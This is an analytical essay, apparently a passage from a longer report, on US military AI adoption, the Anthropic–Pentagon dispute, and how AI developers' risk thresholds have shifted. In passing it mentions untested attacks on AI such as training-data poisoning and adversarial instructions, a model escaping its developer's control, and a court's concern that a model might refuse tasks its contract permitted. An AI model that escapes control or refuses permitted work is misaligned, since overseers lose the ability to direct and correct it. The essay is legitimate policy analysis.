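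*Alignment* usually means how far an AI system pursues the aims its makers or users intend. Hegseth doesn't define the word or estimate either risk. His ranking of the two risks may be right for some systems. If an assistant that drafts routine letters occasionally misunderstands an instruction, a clerk can correct it, and a year's delay might do more harm than the errors. But the same strategy covers AI agents for battle management, up to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it. He would need a separate argument to show that the ranking holds for those agents too.

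The table sets out what the main provisions take off the list of options and what they leave.

| Provision | Option that becomes unavailable or harder | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Slowness is riskier than imperfect alignment | Holding a system back because nobody understands its behaviour well yet | The law of war, which does not bend to a general ranking of risks |
| Suppliers must make it possible to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release | Buying from a supplier that wants longer for tests | Units have no stated duty to adopt every new model |
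| A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive non-statutory requirements | Relying on the department's own rules to stop a release | The Constitution, acts of Congress and treaties |
| Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use" | Buying a model whose supplier forbids certain lawful uses | The law, as government lawyers read it in the first instance |
| Officials review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI | Training without AI, except at some risk to the budget | A review may still approve the money |

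The board's power to waive rules matters because many of the rules on military AI are departmental policy rather than statute. One is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and it requires senior officials to review certain weapons before the armed services develop or field them. Hegseth's strategy does not exempt the directive from the board's power, though the board may never waive it.

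Hegseth also shifted the burden of justification. An office that refuses to share data with the department's chief AI officer must explain why within seven days, but the strategy sets no similar deadline for explaining why the data are needed. He told officials to approach "risk tradeoffs" and "other subjective questions as if we were at war". In a speech that month, which Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department would treat barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks". Slow testing can put soldiers at risk, but the phrase leaves out the risk that untested weapons can also pose to them.

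A later memorandum is more balanced. Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026 to speed up the fielding of anti-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and if an office has not answered after 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless something material has changed.

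There is a good case for this order, because bases need protection from drones today and a second identical review adds no information. According to the department's release, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the order keeps legal reviews but generally allows ten days for them, and it authorises no violation of law or compromise of safety. Asking commanders to weigh both risks in each case is also better than telling them in advance which is greater, as the January strategy does. However, only officials who refuse have to write a justification, which will tend to push doubtful cases towards approval. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth reissued the guidance in November.

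Abou-Elias and Hartung, researchers at the Quincy Institute, which favours military restraint, object to the whole approach in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*. They complain that the department measures success by how fast it adopts technology and not by how well the technology works. This is a little unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact". Their historical examples are more useful. American generals expected electronic sensors to transform the war in Vietnam, but the Viet Cong found simple countermeasures. After the Gulf War of 1991, contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. Congress's auditors found that the coalition had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target it destroyed. Past exaggeration is a good reason to test claims about AI before relying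 on them, though it doesn't show that AI will disappoint.

### Testing under the new timetable

Before a military unit can run software on its network, an official has to grant an authority to operate, which certifies that the software is secure enough. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, found that authorisation routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days. His impatience is understandable, because if a company releases a better model every two months and authorisation takes four, soldiers will get each model when the public already has one two generations newer.

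Courtney, a US Navy lieutenant who wrote the paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, wants faster adoption too, but he thinks the January strategy leaves the causes of delay in place. The Barrier Removal Board deals with each obstacle after it appears, and it gives the Army no reason to trust an Air Force test. Each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough, so if the Air Force certified an AI system that predicts engine faults, and the Navy wanted a version for its ships' turbines, the Navy would test the system from scratch.

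He also found gaps in what the tests cover. The Pentagon's testing manual covers whether a system works reliably, including with unfamiliar inputs. Separate security rules address attacks on AI, such as corrupting a model's training data or feeding it instructions that make it misbehave. Neither requires testers to attack the system during operational tests, so a system could pass and still be easy for an enemy to fool. The monthly reports to the Pentagon's leaders focus on new capabilities, although systems already in the field can perform worse as conditions change.

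In the defence act of December 2025, Congress ordered some of the missing work: a security policy for AI and a team to write standards for assessing models. The board cannot waive these duties because they are statutory. But the assessment framework is not due until June 2027, and Hegseth wanted the first demonstrations of his seven leading AI projects by July 2026.

Courtney's proposal to sort systems by risk shows that the department had more than two options. An office chatbot would go through automated checks in 72 hours. Another service could accept a logistics or maintenance tool after a 15-day review, while weapons and targeting systems would still need the full process. Most software would then meet Hegseth's deadline, and systems that can kill people would be exempt from it. The proposal's weakness is that a tool for analysing intelligence would get the short review even if commanders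 later used it to choose targets.

Courtney compared rules and procedures and did not test any AI system. His paper is good evidence that the existing process can't meet the 30-day target. It doesn't show that systems fielded under the new timetable fail more often than older ones did, which would require failure rates from both groups.

The department has kept careful rules in at least one area. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-made change to functions that affect safety or security. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the code must go through the same or similar review as human-written code. So officials under the same leadership and pressure found a way to speed up software development without dropping human review.

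The department is relying more on field trials of autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Its leaders wrote in October that "Competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the armed forces buy in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is a more realistic test than a laboratory, and a promise to cut systems that perform badly means the department can still refuse them. But the people near a weapon that fails in combat have not agreed to be part of a trial.

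Marijn Hoijtink, a scholar of military technology, argues in an essay in *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) that experimentation blurs the line between developing a technology and using it in war. Experimentation is also hard to criticise, because its supporters can describe every failure as a lesson for next time. Hegseth's strategy, for example, refers to "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning". This approach works for a weapon only if somebody decides beforehand how many failures would end the programme.

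The planned command is less settled than its timetable suggests. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president could create it alone, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Meanwhile, Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the project's leaders had set their staff near-term deadlines in an internal memo.

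### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, soon refused to accept the "any lawful use" clause. It had supplied the Pentagon since March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September 2025 the department asked it to allow all lawful uses. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company argued that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance would violate people's rights.

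The Pentagon answered that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use equipment they have bought. This argument is strong because voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and because commanders need to know before a battle whether the software will follow their instructions. Anthropic could reply that the Pentagon knew the company's limits in advance and was free to buy something else.

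On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic. The government could have refused a contract with limits and bought from another supplier without punishing Anthropic, so even a convincing case for unrestricted use doesn't show that the designation was necessary.

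Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on four of its five claims. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that she found the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that she called the designation "illegal and baseless". Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. A government lawyer had said the Pentagon would finish phasing out the company's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*.

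On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and the contract permitted. He had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the law depended on what a supplier does, not why. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports the dissent of Judge Karen Henderson, who thought the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

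The judges also disagreed about whether it would have been futile to hear from Anthropic first. Anthropic's petition quotes the majority in Washington as finding that the missing procedure did no harm, because it would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology works, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if asked. These findings could both be true if Hegseth would have ignored the correction, but then the hearing would have been futile only because he had already made up his mind.

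Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. On 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

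### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June, while the courts were considering the dispute, Trump signed a policy that addressed it, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, so Trump allowed for the possibility that a supplier who breaks the rules might still be the best available.

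The memorandum also sets an *assurance standard*, meaning a set of qualities that every AI system the agencies adopt must have by design:

- **Reliability** is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness** is the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions.
- **Steerability** is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
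- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action.

Steerability is close to what researchers mean by alignment. In January Hegseth told his department to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed, and five months later President Trump required something close to alignment in every system. The two documents can be reconciled, because no system is perfectly steerable and Trump did not say how steerable a system must be. He also asked that systems be designed to have these qualities, which is easier than showing that they have them. He gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods.

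Readers disagreed about how much the memorandum changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls it a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the Pentagon's policy for new technologies under Biden, sees more continuity than change, since both presidents made human commanders accountable for AI. But he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy.

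Horowitz is probably right about the text, which keeps testing and human responsibility. But it doesn't settle who decides what counts as lawful. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, raises this question and suggests that Congress should decide (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). The question matters because "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, and the law has few specific rules about AI. If the Pentagon loosens its own rules on autonomous weapons, the clause permits more without anybody renegotiating a contract.

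Trump ordered an update of those rules, Directive 3000.09, within 90 days. People disagreed even about what the rules should cover. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. A Senate panel approved its own provisions that summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

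### No time for a person to decide

Many arguments for military AI are based on speed. Hill and Gerras argue that in fast operations, a force that waits for human approval will lose if an attack unfolds faster than people can think. The strength of this argument depends on how much time people actually have and on who set the pace.

The claim that there is no alternative to automation is strongest for missile defence, where the task has a clear purpose and automation is indispensable. Suppose a missile flies just above the sea at 900 metres a second and a ship's radar detects it 27 kilometres away. The crew has 30 seconds to respond. If six missiles arrive together and an officer needs ten seconds to judge each one, the last decision comes 30 seconds too late. Navies have used guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles since about 1980, and few people think a navy should lose a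 ship to keep the firing decision with an officer.

People still decide beforehand when to turn on the automatic mode, which area it covers and what kinds of object it may attack. These choices matter because the machine can be wrong. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the battery's crew had little time to question this. Better identification of friendly aircraft or stricter limits on when to fire might have solved the problem, but a faster crew would not have.

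The argument is weaker for *targeting support*, where software suggests targets and a person approves them. Some targets vanish quickly, such as a mobile rocket launcher that fires and drives away, but a warehouse will usually still be there tomorrow. Software can also search more evidence than an analyst can, which may help protect civilians if analysts use the time it saves to check more carefully. But suppose five officers work ten hours a day and a careful review takes 30 minutes. They can review 100 targets a day. If the software suggests 1,000 a day, each gets three minutes. The commander can then say there is no time for full reviews, but only because he wants to get through the whole list. He could appoint more reviewers or strike fewer targets.

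*Governing Acceleration*, an essay in the Oxford Political Review by the Oxford student Anisha Mohammed, makes a similar point about decision-support systems in general. She argues that a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover them, and that commanders may come to see hesitation as incompetence. She proposes planned delays for especially risky decisions, human review before a conflict escalates, and separate teams to challenge the software's suggestions. An opponent who accepts no such delays could gain from them, which is a serious objection in a battle between mobile forces but a much weaker one when the target is a building.

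Governments may also use AI to decide whether to start a war. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways this could happen. An automated defence might start a conflict by itself, for example if two countries' underwater drones reacted to each other, or software might advise leaders. Erskine and Miller call a more direct role for existing AI in these decisions "imminent and inevitable" because AI is already common elsewhere, it would be useful, and states think they need it to keep up with rivals. Like Hill and Gerras's evidence, these are good reasons to expect states to try this, but they don't show that leaders will let software decide for them. Erskine and Miller want to prepare for the change and direct it, and they warn that people tend to defer to a computer's answer.

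Leaders facing a nuclear attack do have little time to decide, but this is partly a result of policy. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and much less if launched from a nearby submarine. After officers have detected an attack and briefed the president, he may have only a few minutes to decide. In a 2019 essay, "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'", Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were shortening this time so much that the United States should consider an automated system to order its response. They reasoned that an enemy who expected to destroy the government before it could react might be tempted to strike first.

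False alarms are the obvious danger. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the report was a mistake, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. One good decision doesn't prove that people are generally better than machines at spotting errors, but an automated system that relied on the satellite data would have treated the warning as real. Engineers also can't measure how often such a system would be wrong by testing it against real nuclear attacks.

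AI could also give the president more time by helping analysts check a warning faster, while leaving the decision to him. He has to decide within minutes only if he wants to launch land-based missiles before the enemy destroys them. The United States also keeps nuclear missiles on submarines, which are very hard to find. As long as the submarines survive and the government can still reach them, the president can wait to see whether the warheads are real before he responds.

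## How the accepted level of risk moves

Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, but he did not say how much risk would be too much. Safety engineers try to set that limit, called a *risk threshold*, before they judge a system. Nobody may use a system that exceeds the threshold until someone reduces its risk. Without a threshold, a company or army can accept whatever risk its finished system turns out to have.

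### Setting the limit first

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on commercial reactors, was one of the first to put numbers on such limits. In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981), he proposed an upper bound on the risk from a nuclear plant and a lower target for its designers. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, quote figures he recommended for both. The upper bound is about 1 death a year for every 10,000 people, which he thought equal to the everyday risks that people normally accept. The design target is 1 death a year for every 100 million people. In a town of 100,000 people, the upper bound would allow ten deaths a year, and the target would allow one death in a thousand years.

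The passage they quote also gives the target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which doesn't match 1 in 100 million, or 0.01 per million. The 0.1 is probably the error, because Starr described the target as about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. Storms, floods and lightning kill very roughly one American in a million each year, and a hundredth of that is 1 in 100 million.

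Starr set the design target 10,000 times lower than the upper bound because engineers can only estimate a plant's risk from its design, and they may be wrong. Even if they underestimated the risk a thousandfold, a plant that met the target on paper would still be within the upper bound.

Once there is a limit, engineers can work out how reliable each protective part has to be. Suppose a tank at a chemical works overfills about once every ten years, and regulators will accept a leak no more than once in 50,000 years. The automatic shut-off valve can then fail in at most one of every 5,000 overfills. Khlaaf and West reproduce a scale of four "Safety Integrity Levels", on which this valve would need level 3, for parts that fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times they are needed. A designer whose valve fails once in 500 times has to improve it or add another safeguard.

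Khlaaf and West say that American limits of this kind mostly came out of broad democratic deliberation. The NRC's *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* gives their view some support. The commission wanted to "broadly define an acceptable level of radiological risk", and it held two public workshops in 1981 and four public meetings in 1982 while drawing up its goals. Starr thought that in a democracy, a technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, but he also proposed limits of his own. He was hardly neutral, since he had founded the Electric Power Research Institute, the research body of the American electricity companies. The NRC's history of the safety goals has a section on the institute's proposal. So the nuclear industry also suggested how much risk the public should accept, but a public body then made the decision.

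### Old words with new meanings

Khlaaf and West, who work at the AI Now Institute, argue that governments have not agreed how much harm from AI is tolerable, so the companies that build it have decided for themselves. They say these companies and some AI safety organisations then use the race with China and speculation about human extinction to justify adopting AI quickly in the armed forces. These groups also describe their tests in the vocabulary of safety engineering, so an official may think that a system has met an established standard when it has not.

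One of the terms is *safety case*, which in engineering means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. People set the limit on risk first, and engineers then write the case to show that the system meets it. Google DeepMind, however, has written of "a robustness target set based on a safety case". Khlaaf and West object that this reverses the order. They also criticise "affirmative cases", in which a developer argues that its models will not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. The developers do not define "undermine" or "catastrophe", and they set no numerical threshold that a model could fail to meet.

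*Red-teaming* has changed its meaning too. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. AI developers use the word for trying to get harmful outputs from a model and then adjusting its safeguards. Khlaaf and West think this is closer to stress-testing and cannot show that a system is safe if nobody has specified where people will use it. They contrast it with aviation, where officials approve each design against requirements for that type of aircraft. A hospital board that hears its chatbot has "passed red-teaming" learns that testers tried to make it say dangerous things, but not how often it gives the wrong dose to a patient who asks an ordinary question.

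Starr observed that people often give extra weight to serious harm to one person, so they consider a year of disability for one person worse than a day of disability for each of 365 people. He thought that democracies combine this concern for individuals with concern for society as a whole, while autocracies and armies give too much weight to society as a whole. Khlaaf and West see the race argument as a move towards the autocratic way of weighing harm, because it makes national advantage a reason for soldiers and civilians to accept harm.

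Khlaaf and West also think the policy could defeat its own purpose. If the United States fields unreliable AI to stay ahead of China, its enemies may exploit the weaknesses. In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, said that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants. Khlaaf and West reply that safety engineering makes power plants reliable.

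They are convincing about how the words have changed meaning and about who is setting the limits. A procurement officer who has read safety cases for aircraft could easily be misled by a new meaning, though it would do no harm if everyone knew it. Their evidence that race claims caused the change is weaker. AI never had an agreed numerical threshold to loosen, and they do not compare decisions made with and without a race claim. One of their most serious examples is an Israeli algorithm that estimated how many civilians an attack might affect by counting mobile phones in the area. It took no account of switched-off phones or children without phones. This is a disturbing failure of measurement, but it doesn't show that a race with China lowered anybody's standards. Many people who warn of extinction, such as those at MIRI, also want much stricter limits on AI.

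### The cost of waiting

A fixed threshold can cause deaths as well as prevent them. Suppose that software for checking prescriptions would prevent 50 deaths a year in a country's hospitals and cause 5, but the threshold allows only 2. If the developer needs another year to meet the threshold, waiting leads to 45 more deaths than using the software during that year. The hospitals could instead use it while the developer improves it. Nuclear limits have the same weakness, because they cover deaths from reactors but not deaths from the air pollution of coal plants that run in their place.

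This is a good objection to a badly chosen threshold, but people can count benefits when they choose the threshold. Starr did, since he based his upper bound on risks that people already accept. Khlaaf and West likewise say that a threshold should come from a "societally accepted risk-benefit trade-off". If the software saves ten lives for every death it causes, the body that set the threshold should reconsider it. Costs also matter once a system is within the threshold, because engineers then reduce the remaining risk only as far as is reasonably practicable.

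A fixed threshold stops the developer from changing the limit on its own when a launch is close. This is useful because the developer gains from the launch while other people bear much of the risk. In the prescription example, the patients at risk are also the ones who benefit, and somebody has estimated both effects. A claim that delay would help China usually comes with no such estimate. It may still be true, but anyone who uses it to justify accepting more risk should estimate how much harm delay would do and support that estimate as carefully as they expect others to support theirs.

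With AI, nobody may even be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but says that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It responded to the uncertainty by adding safeguards. These have the same purpose as Starr's gap, although Starr could say how wide his gap was.

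### From total risk to marginal risk

AI companies often judge a release by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what would exist without it. *Total risk* is all the risk that exists once the system is in use, whatever its source. If a hundred websites already explain how to pick a simple lock, a chatbot that also explains it adds almost no marginal risk, even though the total risk of burglary remains serious. Refusing to answer would prevent very few burglaries and would inconvenience locksmiths.

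The result of a risk assessment depends on what the company compares its system with. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, defines dangerous abilities against a fixed baseline. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline stays the same as AI improves, whereas a comparison with competitors' existing releases gets easier to pass, because every risky release makes the next one look more normal.

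Suppose one company releases a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A second company then releases a model with the same risk, and regulators allow it because it is no worse than the first. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99², or about 2 per cent. The same rule would allow any number of further models with the same risk.

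| Models released, each with a 1% risk | Chance that at least one causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |

Every model in the table passes the same test, and no company adds more than one percentage point of risk, but the public faces the total. A threshold for the total risk of, say, 5 per cent would have stopped the releases after the fifth model.

The total rises this fast only if the risks are independent. If the danger is that a terrorist could get instructions for a weapon, and the first model already provides them, a second model adds little. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, a second model adds another chance of escape. A company that relies on marginal risk therefore has to say which danger it means, and may have to give different answers for different dangers.

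The limit can also drift upwards. Suppose that regulators accept any model that is at most 10 per cent riskier than the most recent one. If each company uses the whole allowance, the permitted risk goes from 1 per cent to 1.1 and then 1.21, and by the tenth step it reaches 2.6 per cent, although nobody decided to accept that level. A rule that compared every model with the first would have capped the risk at 1.1 per cent.

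People sometimes use human error as the baseline instead, arguing that an AI system is acceptable if it fails no more often than an average person. Khlaaf and West reject this for safety-critical systems because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. For a medical chatbot, a comparison with nurses is still useful because patients need advice from someone. But even if the chatbot and the nurses had the same average error rate, a faulty update could give thousands of patients the same wrong advice on the same day, whereas nurses make their mistakes separately.

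### OpenAI's rule about competitors

OpenAI also allows for competitors in the same framework. It says that another developer might release a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. (Critical is the level above High, for abilities that could create entirely new kinds of threat.) Severe harm would then be more likely whatever OpenAI did, and its own safeguards could do less to prevent it. If OpenAI could rigorously confirm that this had happened, it might lower the safeguards it requires, on three conditions:

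- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support this.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line in OpenAI's announcement that said the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system. The next sentence of the post set conditions on doing so. OpenAI has to wait for an actual release rather than act on a rumour or a forecast. It also has to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. If two companies both followed that condition, they could not undercut each other indefinitely, because neither could go below the other. But a careless company that had made no such promise could still lead the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

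The first condition matters most. Suppose a rival's model carries a 1 per cent risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's model would add an independent risk of 0.2 per cent with full safeguards and 0.9 per cent with weaker ones. The weaker safeguards would still be more protective than the rival's, but the total risk would rise from about 1.2 to about 1.9 per cent. OpenAI doesn't say whether it would call that increase meaningful. On a strict reading, the company could drop only those safeguards that no longer achieve much, such as refusing to give answers that anyone can get from the rival's model, and the rule would be sensible. But each company could use a looser reading to dismiss its own contribution as too small to matter, the same mistake Glover's bandits made about the beans.

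OpenAI also considers competitors in its ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, one factor is the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to that judgment. But it promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, so outsiders may be able to see how much a competitor's conduct counted.

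A limit can also disappear because a company stops tracking the risk. In the same update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks, saying that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society has to respond to many of the problems, but did not think this excused OpenAI from doing its part. OpenAI did not cite competition as a reason, so not every loosening of limits is due to competition.

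The framework may soon change. In May 2026 OpenAI still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. New monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach that level and announced stronger safeguards for its release. The 2025 framework had required the company to halt development at that level until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes controls that begin during research, before release.

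These events are evidence against the simple prediction that competition always lowers safeguards, because OpenAI took on a real burden while its rivals were also building powerful models. They are weaker evidence about the competitor rule, because it applies only when a rival has released a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's change was larger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed since 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

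Anthropic explains that its old policy aimed to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It now thinks that the total risk from all developers matters more. It argues that if one company paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* magazine, as Semafor reports, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

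In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. It had found that the thresholds were too ambiguous to persuade other companies and governments to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And the safeguards it had planned for more dangerous models might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, it cited a report by the research institute RAND that says protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

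The first two reasons explain why the old policy had not led other companies and governments to follow, but neither shows that Anthropic should carry on without adequate safeguards. The third, that the safeguards are difficult, is an odd reason to drop a promise to pause, because such a promise makes a difference only when the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards to be easy to meet, and it deserves some credit for saying openly that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

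Anthropic's argument about total risk is better, but it needs numbers. Suppose that the other developers together pose a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that Anthropic would add an independent 1 per cent. If Anthropic continues and nobody else changes, the total is 10.9 per cent. Its presence makes the world safer only if its research, example and political influence bring the others' risk below about 9.1 per cent. Anthropic may have that much influence, but it has not shown that it does, and its account of what the old policy failed to achieve gives some reason to doubt it.

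Anthropic also admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", though it thinks it likely. Its definition of marginal risk is worded with more certainty than this forecast, comparing Anthropic's own risk with "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The risk from a model may really be unavoidable once a company has trained it and other people have copied it. But the rival, a government or an agreement could still stop or change a rival's next model, so the risk from that model is avoidable. The pauses that AI companies made later in 2026 are a reason not to treat a rival's plans as fixed.

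The new policy still contains some promises to delay, which apply to models powerful enough to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | To delay until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All the relevant competitors have strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
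| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

Pressure to cut safety is strongest in the situation described in the last row, as in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Anthropic has therefore promised to delay in the situation where it would lose least by delaying.

Anthropic also promises less than it recommends. Its policy lists the recommendations and the promises in two columns, and comparing them shows how far the accepted level of risk has moved. Anthropic thinks every frontier developer whose AI could help people make new biological weapons far worse than COVID-19 should be able to resist even well-resourced attackers. But it promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as its existing ones, which it designed mainly against attackers with modest resources, though it would apply them to more uses.

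In return, Anthropic promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms even if its marginal risk is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as the chief executive. The trust's members own no shares in the company and help to choose its board. Anthropic must also explain how it compares with its competitors, what good its continued work does, and what it has done to encourage regulation. These are the right questions, but a company can answer them all well and still release a model that it considers dangerous.

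Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* soften the change a little. Anthropic (2026) said that version 3.1, from April, clarifies that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. In version 3.4, from July, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments do not cover. But Anthropic was always free to pause, and the old pledge was valuable because it removed the option to continue.

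Khlaaf and West wrote before this change, but their main objection applies to it. They argue that without enforceable thresholds, the limits come from "those with self-interest in the development and deployment of AI-based systems". Anthropic partly agrees. It writes in the policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. The two sides disagree about what a company should do until third parties make those decisions.

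### Distorted or just different

People can look at the same risks and reach different decisions without anyone making a mistake. Suppose two hospital boards learn that launching a chatbot now instead of in the spring would cause about eight more serious errors but give 20,000 patients quicker advice. One board launches it and the other waits, because they weigh errors and speed differently.

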